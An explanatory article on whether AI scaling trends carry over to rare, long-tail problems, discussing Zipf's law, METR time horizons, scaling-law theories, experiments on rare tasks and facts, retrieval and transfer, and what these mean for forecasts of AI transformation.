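# Do AI scaling trends extend to rare problems, and what follows for forecasts of AI transformation?

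## What are rare problems, and why do AI forecasts depend on them?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved along fairly regular trends for several years. Forecasters extend those trends to estimate when AI systems will do AI research themselves, and when AI will change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. The trends come mostly from common, well-specified tasks. Real work also includes rare problems, meaning kinds of problem that are uncommon either in the data a system learns from or in the work it does afterwards. Researchers disagree about whether progress on common tasks carries over to rare problems, and many forecast dates depend on the answer.

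When a clerk pays a company's bills, most of them match an order and need only a check and a payment. Some have the wrong quantity, lack an order number or arrive twice, and after a few months the clerk has seen each of these problems many times. Other problems are rare. A supplier goes bankrupt and an administrator writes to claim the money. Two suppliers turn out to have the same name. A flood ruins half a delivery after the company has signed for it but before anyone has unpacked it. A bill arrives in a currency that the country has since abolished. Each of these is unlikely in any given week, and the clerk may never see the abolished currency. But rare problems of one kind or another keep turning up, and the employer relies on the clerk to notice them.

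### The long tail

The odd cases on the clerk's desk form a long tail of many kinds of problem, each rare, that together make up a substantial share of all problems. Zipf's law is a simple way to quantify this. When the kinds are ranked from most to least frequent, their frequency falls as a power of rank. If the power is −1.5, the kind at rank 4 is one-eighth as common as the kind at rank 1; if it is −2, one-sixteenth.

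The share of cases beyond a given rank is the sum of the frequencies beyond that rank divided by the sum of all frequencies. If there are infinitely many kinds, the shares are as follows.

| Share of all cases that lies beyond | Power of −1.5 | Power of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| rank 10 | 23.6% | 5.8% |
| rank 100 | 7.6% | 0.60% |
| rank 1,000 | 2.4% | 0.06% |

With a power of −1.5, each kind beyond rank 1,000 accounts for less than one case in 80,000, but together these kinds account for one case in 41. A clerk who handles 20 bills a day would see a case from this group about every two working days. With a power of −2, the wait would be about 80 working days, so a modest change in the exponent determines whether rare kinds come up regularly or seldom.

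Job statistics don't help much in finding the exponent for a real occupation. The standard American source, the O\*NET database, describes about 1,000 jobs by their tasks, but Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) points out that the entries are broad. For example, the first task listed for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which is too general to use for counting rare problems.

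### Rare, hard and long

A problem can be rare in training data, rare in use, hard, or long. People often conflate these four properties, but some problems on the clerk's desk have some of these properties without the others.

Rarity in training data, rarity in use, difficulty and length are separate properties of a task. The company's own approval form is rare in training data, since no public text contains it, but the clerk fills it in every day. Textbooks cover merger accounting at length, though the clerk may meet it only once in a career. The abolished currency rarely comes up, but it is easy to deal with and takes five minutes once somebody has noticed it. Closing the books at the end of the month takes days and is mostly routine. Deciding whether a supplier's excuse is honest takes a minute and happens every week, but it is hard every time.

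The time a task takes people is at best a rough guide to how difficult it is for AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times people on a set of tasks and then gives AI models the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Success also varies with the kind of work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of the company's own research, AI agents (models that use tools to complete tasks by themselves) succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs and 25% of jobs writing the code that serves finished models to users.

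Most published trends track task length or difficulty, neither of which is the same as rarity. METR deliberately defines length so that it doesn't depend on frequency. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### What the trends measure

A scaling law is a regular relation, usually a power law, between a model's average error and its size, its training data or the computing power behind it. A common form is

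error = E + a × C^(−b)

where C is computing power, E is a floor that no amount of computing power removes, and researchers find a and b by fitting the curve to many training runs. If b is 0.05, ten times the computing power cuts the error above the floor by about 11%. There is no single current value of b, because it depends on the data and the type of model.

For language models the error is usually a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, averaged over a large sample. The averaging is where rare problems drop out of sight. Suppose error simply meant the share of cases a system gets wrong. A kind of problem that makes up one case in 80,000 could then go from total failure to perfect success, and the average would move by about a thousandth of a percentage point. (One theory derives the smooth curve itself from models picking up rarer and rarer skills, which is the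 subject of the next section.)

The time horizon is METR's measure, and it is closer to something an employer might recognise. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, from one-second choices to 30-hour projects, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times. For each agent the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve:

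chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human needs to do the task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The horizon h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The success–duration slope β measures how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

Given h and β, the horizon for any success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β) (METR, 2026), so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A ratio of five implies a β of about 0.86, which would make the 99% horizon about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon. That last figure is only an extrapolation from the formula. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

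The newest values date from November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence with a new task suite. METR had warned that the old suite could not measure reliably above 16 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week, presumably at METR's usual 50% success level, with the horizon doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal's figure is second-hand, from The Information, and most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. For 80% success, the investor and author Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads about 4 hours off METR's earlier chart for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026.

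The third measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. It combines scores from many benchmarks, that is, fixed sets of test tasks. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, since models go from near zero to near perfect on it, and the index joins many of them into one scale. The model behind it is much like METR's curve:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

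C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch estimates all three together from the whole table of scores. The scale's zero and unit are conventions, so a model that scores 300 would not be twice as capable as GPT-5, which scores 150.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores in November 2026. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), puts the current pace at 14 points a year on Epoch's estimate and 16.4 on a version that OpenAI keeps internally. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months,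 which is close to METR's figure. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks because both measures rely on tasks that somebody knew how to score.

None of the three has an axis for how often a kind of problem occurs. In METR's suite, a task's weight depends on how many similar tasks the suite contains, not on how often people meet such tasks at work. The suite is large enough to include some rare problems. The version that METR (2026) released in January had 228 tasks, and if the power is −1.5, 228 bills picked at random from the clerk's desk would include five or six from beyond rank 1,000. But METR did not pick its tasks at random. It wanted tasks that a newcomer could start without background and that a program could mark. Those criteria are sensible for a test, but they probably exclude many rare kinds of problem.

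### From a trend to a date

Epoch AI describes the usual forecasting method as drawing a line on a graph and extending it as far as one dares. *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays, extends the trend in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) until it reaches a level the author judges sufficient for an automated AI researcher. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, extends the trend in METR's time horizon to a "superhuman coder", then goes on to the automation of AI research.

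Kwa and colleagues made a similar projection, which they called naive, that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The November figures would make that date much earlier. Going from a 40-hour week to a 167-hour month takes about two doublings, or seven and a half months at the newer pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi reasons similarly and says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, AI that develops its own successors, perhaps less than a year away.

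His immediate evidence was an investigation of Anthropic by the nonprofit METR, which spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that this holds "at least on the kinds of tasks that we can easily measure".

That qualification matters most at the final step of the inference. A month-long horizon describes performance on tasks like METR's. To automate AI research, a system would have to do a whole job, including whatever problems come up, and economic transformation would require the same in nearly every job. If a system handled the clerk's 100 most common kinds of case perfectly and nothing else, it would fail on 7.6% or 0.6% of bills, depending on the exponent, and someone would still have to catch those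 failures. METR rejects the idea that an 8-hour horizon means AI can automate all jobs, partly because it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

Rare problems can also affect the slope of the line. Once systems have mastered the common cases, most of the remaining improvement has to come from rare ones, and progress may not continue at the same rate there. Where the threshold should sit also depends on whether systems must handle rare problems themselves. They must if the forecast requires research to run without people, but not if it requires only a large speed-up, because people can then handle the odd cases.

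### Three positions

One view is that the trend already reflects progress on rare problems. A week-long project contains hundreds of steps, some of them unusual, so an agent that finishes it must have handled the unusual ones. Kwa and colleagues attribute the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, and better reasoning and tool use, all of which should help with unfamiliar problems too. They also scored their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task was novel or its environment kept changing. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner ones. However, even the messiest of these tasks were tidy compared with a real job, and the paper does not rule out slower progress across the full range of a software engineer's work. If the pace really is the same, a shortfall on rare problems is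 only a delay, and if horizons double every 3.6 months, a horizon ten times shorter is about one year behind.

Others expect AI to master rare problems too, but later and with more resources. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, a book excerpt, argues that the difference between automating 99.9% of a process and all of it can be vast, and notes that driverless cars and AI customer service agents still need some human help. Zipf's law gives a reason to expect such a gap. With a power of −1.5, a system must master about 60 kinds of case to cover 90% of the work, about 5,900 to cover 99% and about 590,000 to cover 99.9%. With a power of −2, the numbers are roughly 6, 60 and 600. This assumes that a system learns each kind separately, starting with the most common. Transfer, meaning improvement on one kind of problem that comes from training on another, would reduce these numbers,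 and people who hold this position differ from the more optimistic group in how much transfer they expect.

A more sceptical view is that rare problems need abilities the trend does not measure. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, observes that in real workplaces the task is sometimes unclear, goals shift during a project, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was any good. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success bar on software tasks does not address reliability at all, let alone general ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on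 Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains.

METR's November update included a few tasks of that vaguer kind. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Faisal adds that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was nonetheless "borderline above the bar" on that task, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. METR has too few such tasks to predict how fast models will improve on them, so for now forecasters have no comparable trend to extrapolate.

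## Do larger models learn rarer things?

A language model's average error can fall because the model improves on common problems alone, or because it learns rarer skills as it grows. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a theory in which larger models learn rarer skills. It assumes that predicting text takes a very large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, such as a fact about a poet or a method for adding two numbers. In this theory, a model either has a skill or lacks it, and training adds skills in order of how much each one reduces the average error.

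### From separate skills to a smooth curve

Number the skills from most to least used, and let their frequencies follow Zipf's law. The share of cases that call on skill k is then

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive number and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes all the shares add up to one. Suppose that each case needs exactly one skill. The model's average error on a case is b if it lacks the skill and a if it has it. A model with the first n skills therefore has an average error of

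error = a + (b − a) × (share of cases beyond skill n)

That share is the sum of p_k over every k greater than n. An integral approximates the sum well when n is large, and the integral of k^(−(α+1)) from n to infinity is n^(−α)/α. So

error ≈ a + (b − a) × n^(−α) / (α × ζ(α+1))

The error above the floor a is proportional to n^(−α), a power law, even though the model learns each skill all at once.

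The value of n depends on the size of the model and the amount of data. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), n is proportional to the number of parameters N, and the excess error falls as N^(−α). To find the effect of data, we can assume that a model needs τ examples of a skill to learn it. Skill k appears about D × p_k times in D training examples, so the rarest skill the model learns is skill n, where D × p_n = τ. Because p_n is proportional to n^(−(α+1)), n grows as D^(1/(α+1)) and the excess error falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

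With α = 0.5, frequencies follow a power law with exponent −1.5, as in the heavier-tailed version of the clerk's desk. Let a = 0 and b = 1, so the error is the share of cases the model fails. Suppose also that a skill takes 100 examples to learn.

| Training examples | Rarest skill learned | Number of skills learned | Cases that still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 case in 10,000 | about 245 | 4.9% |
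| 10 million | 1 case in 100,000 | about 1,140 | 2.3% |
| 100 million | 1 case in 1 million | about 5,270 | 1.1% |

A model trained on ten times as much data learns skills that are ten times rarer. This follows from D × p_n = τ, so it holds for any α. A model with ten times as many parameters, and enough data to use them, learns ten times as many skills. If α = 0.5, the rarest of these is about 32 times rarer than the smaller model's rarest skill.

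If the theory is right, a smooth trend in the average consists of steady progress on rarer and rarer problems, so a forecaster who extends the trend has already counted them. That would support the optimists in the previous section. But in this example, cutting the failure rate by a factor of ten takes 100 times the parameters and 1,000 times the data.

Rare skills may account for a larger share of cases in language. Michaud and colleagues measured how error fell with size in Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and got an exponent of 0.083, which means that ten times the parameters removes only 17% of the excess error. If α is also 0.083, more than half of all cases lie beyond the thousandth skill, compared with 2.4% when α is 0.5. Much of the error concerns details of wording that no employer would pay for, so the exponent for useful work could be quite different.

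### What the theory assumes

The theory works on data built to fit it. Michaud and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict whether the number of ones in three particular positions of a 100-bit string was odd or even. The puzzle had 500 versions, each with its own three positions, and the versions' frequencies followed Zipf's law with α = 0.4. The average error fell smoothly as the researchers added data or made the networks wider. On any single version, though, a network did no better than chance until it reached some threshold, then solved the puzzle. The networks learned the versions roughly in order of frequency.

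This makes it hard to forecast a particular rare skill, because you can't predict the jump in its score from earlier scores. A forecaster would need to know how often the skill appears in the training data and how many examples a model needs to learn it. For most skills used at work, nobody knows either number.

Real language models fit the theory less neatly. The researchers tracked the error on individual words and word fragments across Pythia models from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. The error dropped once, at a particular size, on some of these but fell at several sizes on most, which suggests that a typical prediction draws on several skills. They also automatically grouped predictions that seemed to rely on the same skill, and found that the groups' frequencies roughly followed the power law the theory requires, a result they call tentative.

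The assumption that skills are separate matters most here, because it rules out transfer between them. The assumption that every skill gives the same gain matters less. Michaud and colleagues tried several alternatives to it and still got curves that were exactly or nearly power laws.

In this theory, a skill's value also depends on how often it is needed. A bankrupt supplier's letter may put more money at risk than a thousand wrong quantities, but if the letter is a thousand times rarer, learning to handle it reduces the average error only a thousandth as much as learning to correct quantities. Frequency here means frequency in the training data, so under this theory no amount of scale would teach a model the company's own approval form, which isn't in that data.

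### Other routes to the same curve

*Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) is one of two papers from 2026 that derive scaling laws in other ways. It keeps the ranked list of skills but says less about how a network stores them. It defines a frontier, the rank at which learning effectively stops, and works out how far model size, data and training time each push it. The resource that pushes the frontier least far determines the error. The paper also shows that the exponent for data is the same whether a skill takes one example or many to learn, and it allows for networks in which doubling the parameters less than doubles the number of skills they can hold.

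Training compute is usually approximated as proportional to model size times the amount of data, and both must grow for a model to learn rarer skills. Skills ten times rarer need ten times the data and, with α = 0.5, 4.6 times the parameters to hold the extra skills, so about 46 times the computing power. With α = 0.083, they need about 84 times. If a company's computing power for training grew fivefold a year, it would reach skills ten times rarer about every two and a half years, not counting gains from better algorithms.

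*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) does not assume that models learn separate skills. It starts from two measurable properties of text. The next word becomes easier to predict when more of the preceding words are known, and the remaining uncertainty shrinks as a power −γ of the length of context. The statistical link between two words weakens with the distance between them, as a power −β. A model trained on little data can't distinguish faint long-distance links from noise, so it can use only nearby words. With more data it can use words further back, and its error falls as a power −γ/(2β) of the amount of data. The predicted exponent matched the measured one for small language models trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles.

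So a smooth curve is not by itself evidence that a model is learning rarer skills. The model might be learning to use longer contexts, which need not help more with rare problems than with common ones. Cagnetta and colleagues also point to work in which power laws appear even though the data contain no explicit one. The theories seem to agree that the slope depends heavily on the data. Maloney (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, found that performance levels off where the power law in the data ends, so more text helps only as long as it contains rare things the model has not yet learned.

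### Why small models fail at rare tasks

Testing whether size itself helps with rare tasks requires controlling how rare the tasks are. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, starting with small artificial networks and then using language models of up to 4 billion parameters.

They begin with a puzzle about small models. A small model might merely be a slow learner that would catch up if it saw more data. The standard formula for language models suggests otherwise, because it has separate terms for size and data:

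error = floor + A/N^0.46 + B/D^0.51

With unlimited data, the formula's last term disappears but the term for model size remains. If a large model has the best balance of size and data for its computing budget, the formula implies that a model less than about a quarter as large could never match it, even with unlimited data. This assumes that the formula holds for unlimited data, which Huang and colleagues warn it may not. The smaller model must therefore be unable to learn something in the data, and the experiments were meant to identify what that is.

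The artificial data mixed 32 tasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. In each task, a network had to compute some numbers from a random input, and these depended strongly on some features of the input and weakly on others. All the tasks shared one internal layer, whose width limited how many features the network could keep. Every task was easy enough for the networks to represent, so any failure had to come from competition between tasks.

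Huang and colleagues proved that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the largest product of frequency and strength. Suppose there are 32 tasks, the kth most common task has a frequency proportional to 1/k, and the strengths of each task's features fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The product is then proportional to 1/25 for the fifth feature of the most common task and 1/32 for the main feature of the rarest, so the network learns five features of the most common task before it learns anything about the rarest. It needs a width of about 45 to start learning the rarest task, even though there are only 32 tasks. If frequencies fall as 1/k² instead, it needs about 115.

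Networks of different widths behaved as the rule predicted, and training up to ten times longer did not let the narrow ones catch up. In a simpler version with one feature per task, a network of width N learned almost exactly the N most common tasks. When some tasks were more complicated than others, frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning. A common task spread over many weak features could come after a rarer, simpler one. This differs from the quantization model, in which frequency alone determines the order, and it seems more plausible for real work. The abolished currency is very rare but simple, while a messy dispute with a supplier might be both more common and harder to learn.

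### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

The rule describes where training ends up, and forgetting explains how it gets there. Each training step adjusts the network to reduce its error on the latest batch of examples, and every task adjusts the same shared layer. A rare example improves the network a little, but the many batches of common examples that follow undo the improvement before the next rare example arrives.

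Huang and colleagues prove that training on the common tasks changes the shared layer only slightly when those tasks have little error left. A narrow network never has room for all of the common tasks' features, so training on them keeps changing the layer and undoing the rare task's improvement. In a wide network, the common tasks reach a low error, so their adjustments shrink and the rare task's improvement survives. Huang and colleagues also prove that a rare feature stays in the network only if its frequency multiplied by its strength exceeds the same product for the weakest common feature the network has kept.

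Training on a common task can erase most of what a model has learned about a rare one. In a version of the paper's model with one unit and two tasks, what the unit has learned about the rare task is multiplied by roughly e^(−2ηG) over G steps on the common task, where η is the step size. With η at 0.001 and a gap of 1,280 steps, about 8% would remain.

To test this directly, the researchers repeatedly withheld a rare task for between 64 and 1,280 steps throughout training, then put it back in one concentrated batch. They sized each batch to keep the task's overall frequency the same. Longer gaps hurt networks of every width, and narrow ones far more, so frequency was not all that mattered. Narrow networks learned something from each batch but lost nearly all of it by the next, while wide networks kept enough to build on.

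### The same test in language models

The language models were versions of OLMo, an open model whose training data and code are public. Huang and colleagues trained five sizes, with nominally 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of ordinary text. They inserted tasks that could not already have been in the text. To create these tasks, they picked 100 tokens at random and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model saw two of these tokens and had to predict a third token that showed whether the first number was smaller than the second. In the addition task, it had to predict the token for the sum of the two numbers, with 100 subtracted from totals of 100 or more.

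Each task had 10,000 possible examples, and half of them never appeared in training, so a model that had only memorised its training examples would fail on that half. The inserted examples ranged in frequency from 7.8 in a thousand to 2.4 in a hundred million, or roughly from a thousand in every batch to one in every ten batches. The lowest rate gives about 5,000 examples over 50,000 batches.

Larger models learned the comparison task at lower frequencies than smaller ones did, and they also got held-out examples right. They had learned the hidden order of the tokens. In a model that had learned the task, the researchers found a single internal direction that encoded this order, and altering it changed the model's answers as expected 96% of the time. Addition was harder, and only the larger models at the higher frequencies went from memorising examples to solving new ones. To compare how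 much of each task's structure the different sizes had learned, the researchers used comparison examples at 2.4 per million but addition examples at 7.8 per thousand.

Longer gaps between examples made learning worse here too. Inserting 100 examples every 100 batches left a model with a higher error than inserting one example in every batch, although the total number of examples was the same.

The researchers also measured interference by comparing the direction in which each training batch pushed the model with the direction that would have improved the comparison task. A value of 1 would mean the same direction and 0 an unrelated one. When a batch contained the task, the value was 0.08 (± 0.02) in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 (± 0.04) in the 300-million one. In the 20-million model it varied widely from batch to batch. They then isolated the push from ordinary text, which should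 be unrelated to the task. In the 20-million model its value was 0.10 (± 0.09), so ordinary text kept changing the units that the task needed. In the 1-billion model it averaged less than 0.0001, varying by about 0.02 either way.

This is strong evidence that size helps with rare tasks, because the researchers set the frequencies themselves and changed little else. It is less clear how far the result extends, since they tested only two tiny tasks with exact answers, and their largest model was far smaller than a commercial one. The researchers also chose frequencies similar to those of tasks that OLMo learns anyway, so the rarest tasks remain untested. And 5,000 examples is far more than anyone has written about a problem like the clerk's, in which a flood ruined half a delivery between signature and unpacking.

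Huang and colleagues add that showing a model more examples of a rare task may be cheaper than building a larger model. Developers can do this when they know which task they want, for instance through reinforcement learning on that task, but it doesn't help with rare problems that nobody thought to list.

### Rare words

Rare words can test the idea that a skill takes a fixed number of examples. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested language models with around 150 million parameters, which other researchers had trained on 10 million or 100 million words, about as much as a child might hear or read. For each word, the test paired a sentence that used it correctly with one in which it had swapped places with a different word, as in a boat sleeping on a mat. A model passed if it gave the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

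Accuracy fell by about 21 percentage points from common words to rare ones in the models trained on 10 million words, and by about 16 points in those trained on 100 million. The drop was larger for meaning (32 and 29 points) than for grammar. Types of model also differed much more on rare words than on common ones, so a test made of common words would miss much of the difference between good and poor designs.

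Algayres and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words understood a word better than models trained on 10 million did, even when the word had appeared equally often in both training sets. A fixed threshold of examples can't explain that difference. The additional text about other things seems to have helped the models learn more from each example, perhaps because they knew more about the surrounding words. That would be a form of transfer, and it makes the calculations above too pessimistic by an unknown amount. The models were all small, so the result doesn't show whether a larger model gains more from this effect.

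### Rare facts

Facts are the hardest case for transfer, because knowing where a thousand poets were born barely helps in guessing where another was born. Their appearances in training text are also easy to count. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues searched 2.1 terabytes of training text for documents that mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence.

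The largest model they tested, the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000, a gain of roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase. The count is crude, since only about 60% of the documents in a sample they checked by hand contained useful information. Difficulty doesn't explain the pattern, because people given the relevant article did best on the questions with the fewest documents. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents for some of the questions. The second version did much worse on the questions that had previously had many documents, which suggests that the documents caused the higher accuracy.

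Larger models knew more rare facts. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of BLOOM's size. Kandpal and colleagues extended the line and concluded that matching people, or a good system built for the purpose, would take more than 10^18 parameters, over five million times the size of the largest BLOOM. Elsewhere in the paper they give 10^15 as enough for competitive accuracy. Both numbers are better read as showing how slowly accuracy rose with size than as predictions. The line was based on models from one 2022 family, the largest about 300 times the size of the smallest. More data looked no more promising, because five times as much usually brought only small gains. If accuracy rises 10 points with each tenfold increase in relevant documents, a fivefold increase would be expected to add about 7 points.

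Rare facts are still difficult for later, better-trained models. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 short questions that models must answer from memory, such as which university gave David Hibbett his bachelor's degree. In September 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 55.6 out of 100, ahead of GPT-5. That result is more than a year old, and newer models may well score higher.

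The score is the harmonic mean of two percentages, the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly, so a model can raise its score by declining to guess, without knowing more rare facts. A model that attempted 60 questions in 100 and got 45 right would score 56, about the same as one that attempted them all and got 56 right. Haas and colleagues also favoured questions that three leading models had got wrong, so the test is useful for comparing models but harder than a random sample of rare facts. It therefore can't confirm or refute Kandpal and colleagues' line. To test that line, somebody would have to count documents in a frontier model's training data, which developers generally keep private.

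Models can also fail on facts that were in their training data. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes 2,104 questions on matters that users care about, selected because they were difficult for a set of open models. The answers are all in Wikipedia, which is available to anyone who trains a language model, so those models had very probably encountered them in training and either not retained them or failed to produce them. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of the field, describes two ways a model can fail to produce a fact it has retained. Software that generates text commonly discards the least likely continuations, which may include a rare fact. Later training to make a model helpful and safe can also teach it to give vague answers to obscure questions.

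### Looking things up

A system doesn't need to remember a fact that it can look up. In retrieval, a search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the text the model reads before it answers. The fact then needs to appear in only one document, as long as the search finds that document.

Kandpal and colleagues first simulated a perfect search by giving models the part of the Wikipedia article that contained the answer. Accuracy rose steeply, most of all on the rarest facts. The models then did better on rare facts than on common ones, as people do, which reversed the usual pattern. This is probably because questions about obscure subjects tend to be simple when the relevant text is provided. With an ordinary keyword search that returned three paragraphs, the gains were smaller but still largest for rare facts, even though the search worked slightly less well on them.

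AI systems don't need to be as enormous as the models in Kandpal and colleagues' extrapolation to answer questions about rare facts, because they can look the facts up. They can also look up what they need for many of the clerk's rare problems. An old exchange rate for the abolished currency is on some web page, and the approval form is in the company's files. A forecast that assumed AI systems had to memorise all such things would be far too pessimistic.

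Retrieval helps much less when the model has the information but can't apply it. In a medical study that Badhe and colleagues cite, open models missed about 60% of patients' rare diseases even though the prompt contained the relevant symptoms and findings. The models needed to recognise an unusual combination of these. A textbook page on the right disease might have helped, but the model would first have had to identify the disease as a possibility before searching for it. Algayres and colleagues saw a similar split in their small models. A simple retrieval-like method improved nearly all of them on the meaning of rare words but did not improve their grammar.

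Search also can't help when nothing prompts the system to use it. If two suppliers have the same name, for example, the bill looks ordinary, so the system pays the wrong one without checking the correct bank details in the files. Some rare problems have no document to find, because nobody has met them before or because those who did never wrote anything down. For these, a system has to generalize from what it has learned about more common cases.

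## Does skill at common problems carry over to rare ones?

The amount of transfer largely determines how much of the long tail AI can handle. A general skill that transfers can help with hundreds of rare problems, including some that nobody has thought of, whereas without transfer every rare problem needs its own training examples.

Suppose there are 1,000 rare problems, each making up one case in a million, and a system needs 100 examples to learn anything new. Learning each problem separately would take 100 million cases. But suppose each problem requires only three skills from a set of 20, such as reading a legal letter, converting a currency or checking who has the authority to sign. There are 1,140 ways to choose three skills from 20, enough for each of the 1,000 problems to have a different combination. Each skill is part of about 15% of the problems, so a million cases contain about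 150 examples of it. The system would therefore learn all 20 skills in roughly 670,000 cases, 150 times fewer than before. It would need even fewer if the skills also came up in common cases.

This only works if the system can combine the skills. If it applies each of the three skills a problem needs correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it solves 73% of the problems. It also has to recognise which three skills each problem needs. If a problem needs a skill outside the set, mastering all 20 skills in the set won't be enough.

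### Why benchmark scores rise together

Models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, as we would expect if skills transfer widely. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* measures how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.73. Pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, had a median of 0.68, not far below the 0.79 for pairs from the same category.

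Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* estimates how much of the variation in benchmark scores a single number per model can capture. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, then does the same for the variation that remains. The first component captured about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar across science, programming and mathematics benchmarks, so it looks like a measure of general capability. The second was much smaller and only borderline distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers but weak at vision and perhaps at advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

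This resembles the old finding that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean this correlation, not the number of abilities a person has.

With AI models, though, the correlation can arise without any transfer. A model from 2019 will score below one from 2025 on almost any benchmark, so Epoch AI warns that benchmarks will appear to agree more when they cover models with a wide range of release dates. Developers may also be improving many abilities at the same time. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each because customers want them all.

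Benchmark scores would be nearly the same in both worlds, but performance on rare problems would differ. In the contingent world, a rare problem that nobody had paid to train models on would stay unsolved even as every published score rose. Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

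The number of components isn't settled either. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one study that found three factors behind language models' scores and another that found only one. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* cautions that such a common factor measures a tendency to score well on benchmarks, which is related to ability but not the same thing.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they haven't trained on, then checking whether the scores follow general capability. This is hard to do because outsiders don't know what the models have trained on.

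### A test made of unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 comes fairly close to such a test. It consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). One game, for example, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player gets no instructions or stated goal, so it has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. On each turn it sees the grid and takes one action, which depending on the game might be pressing one of five keys, undoing the last move or selecting a cell. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random moves occasionally win it, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

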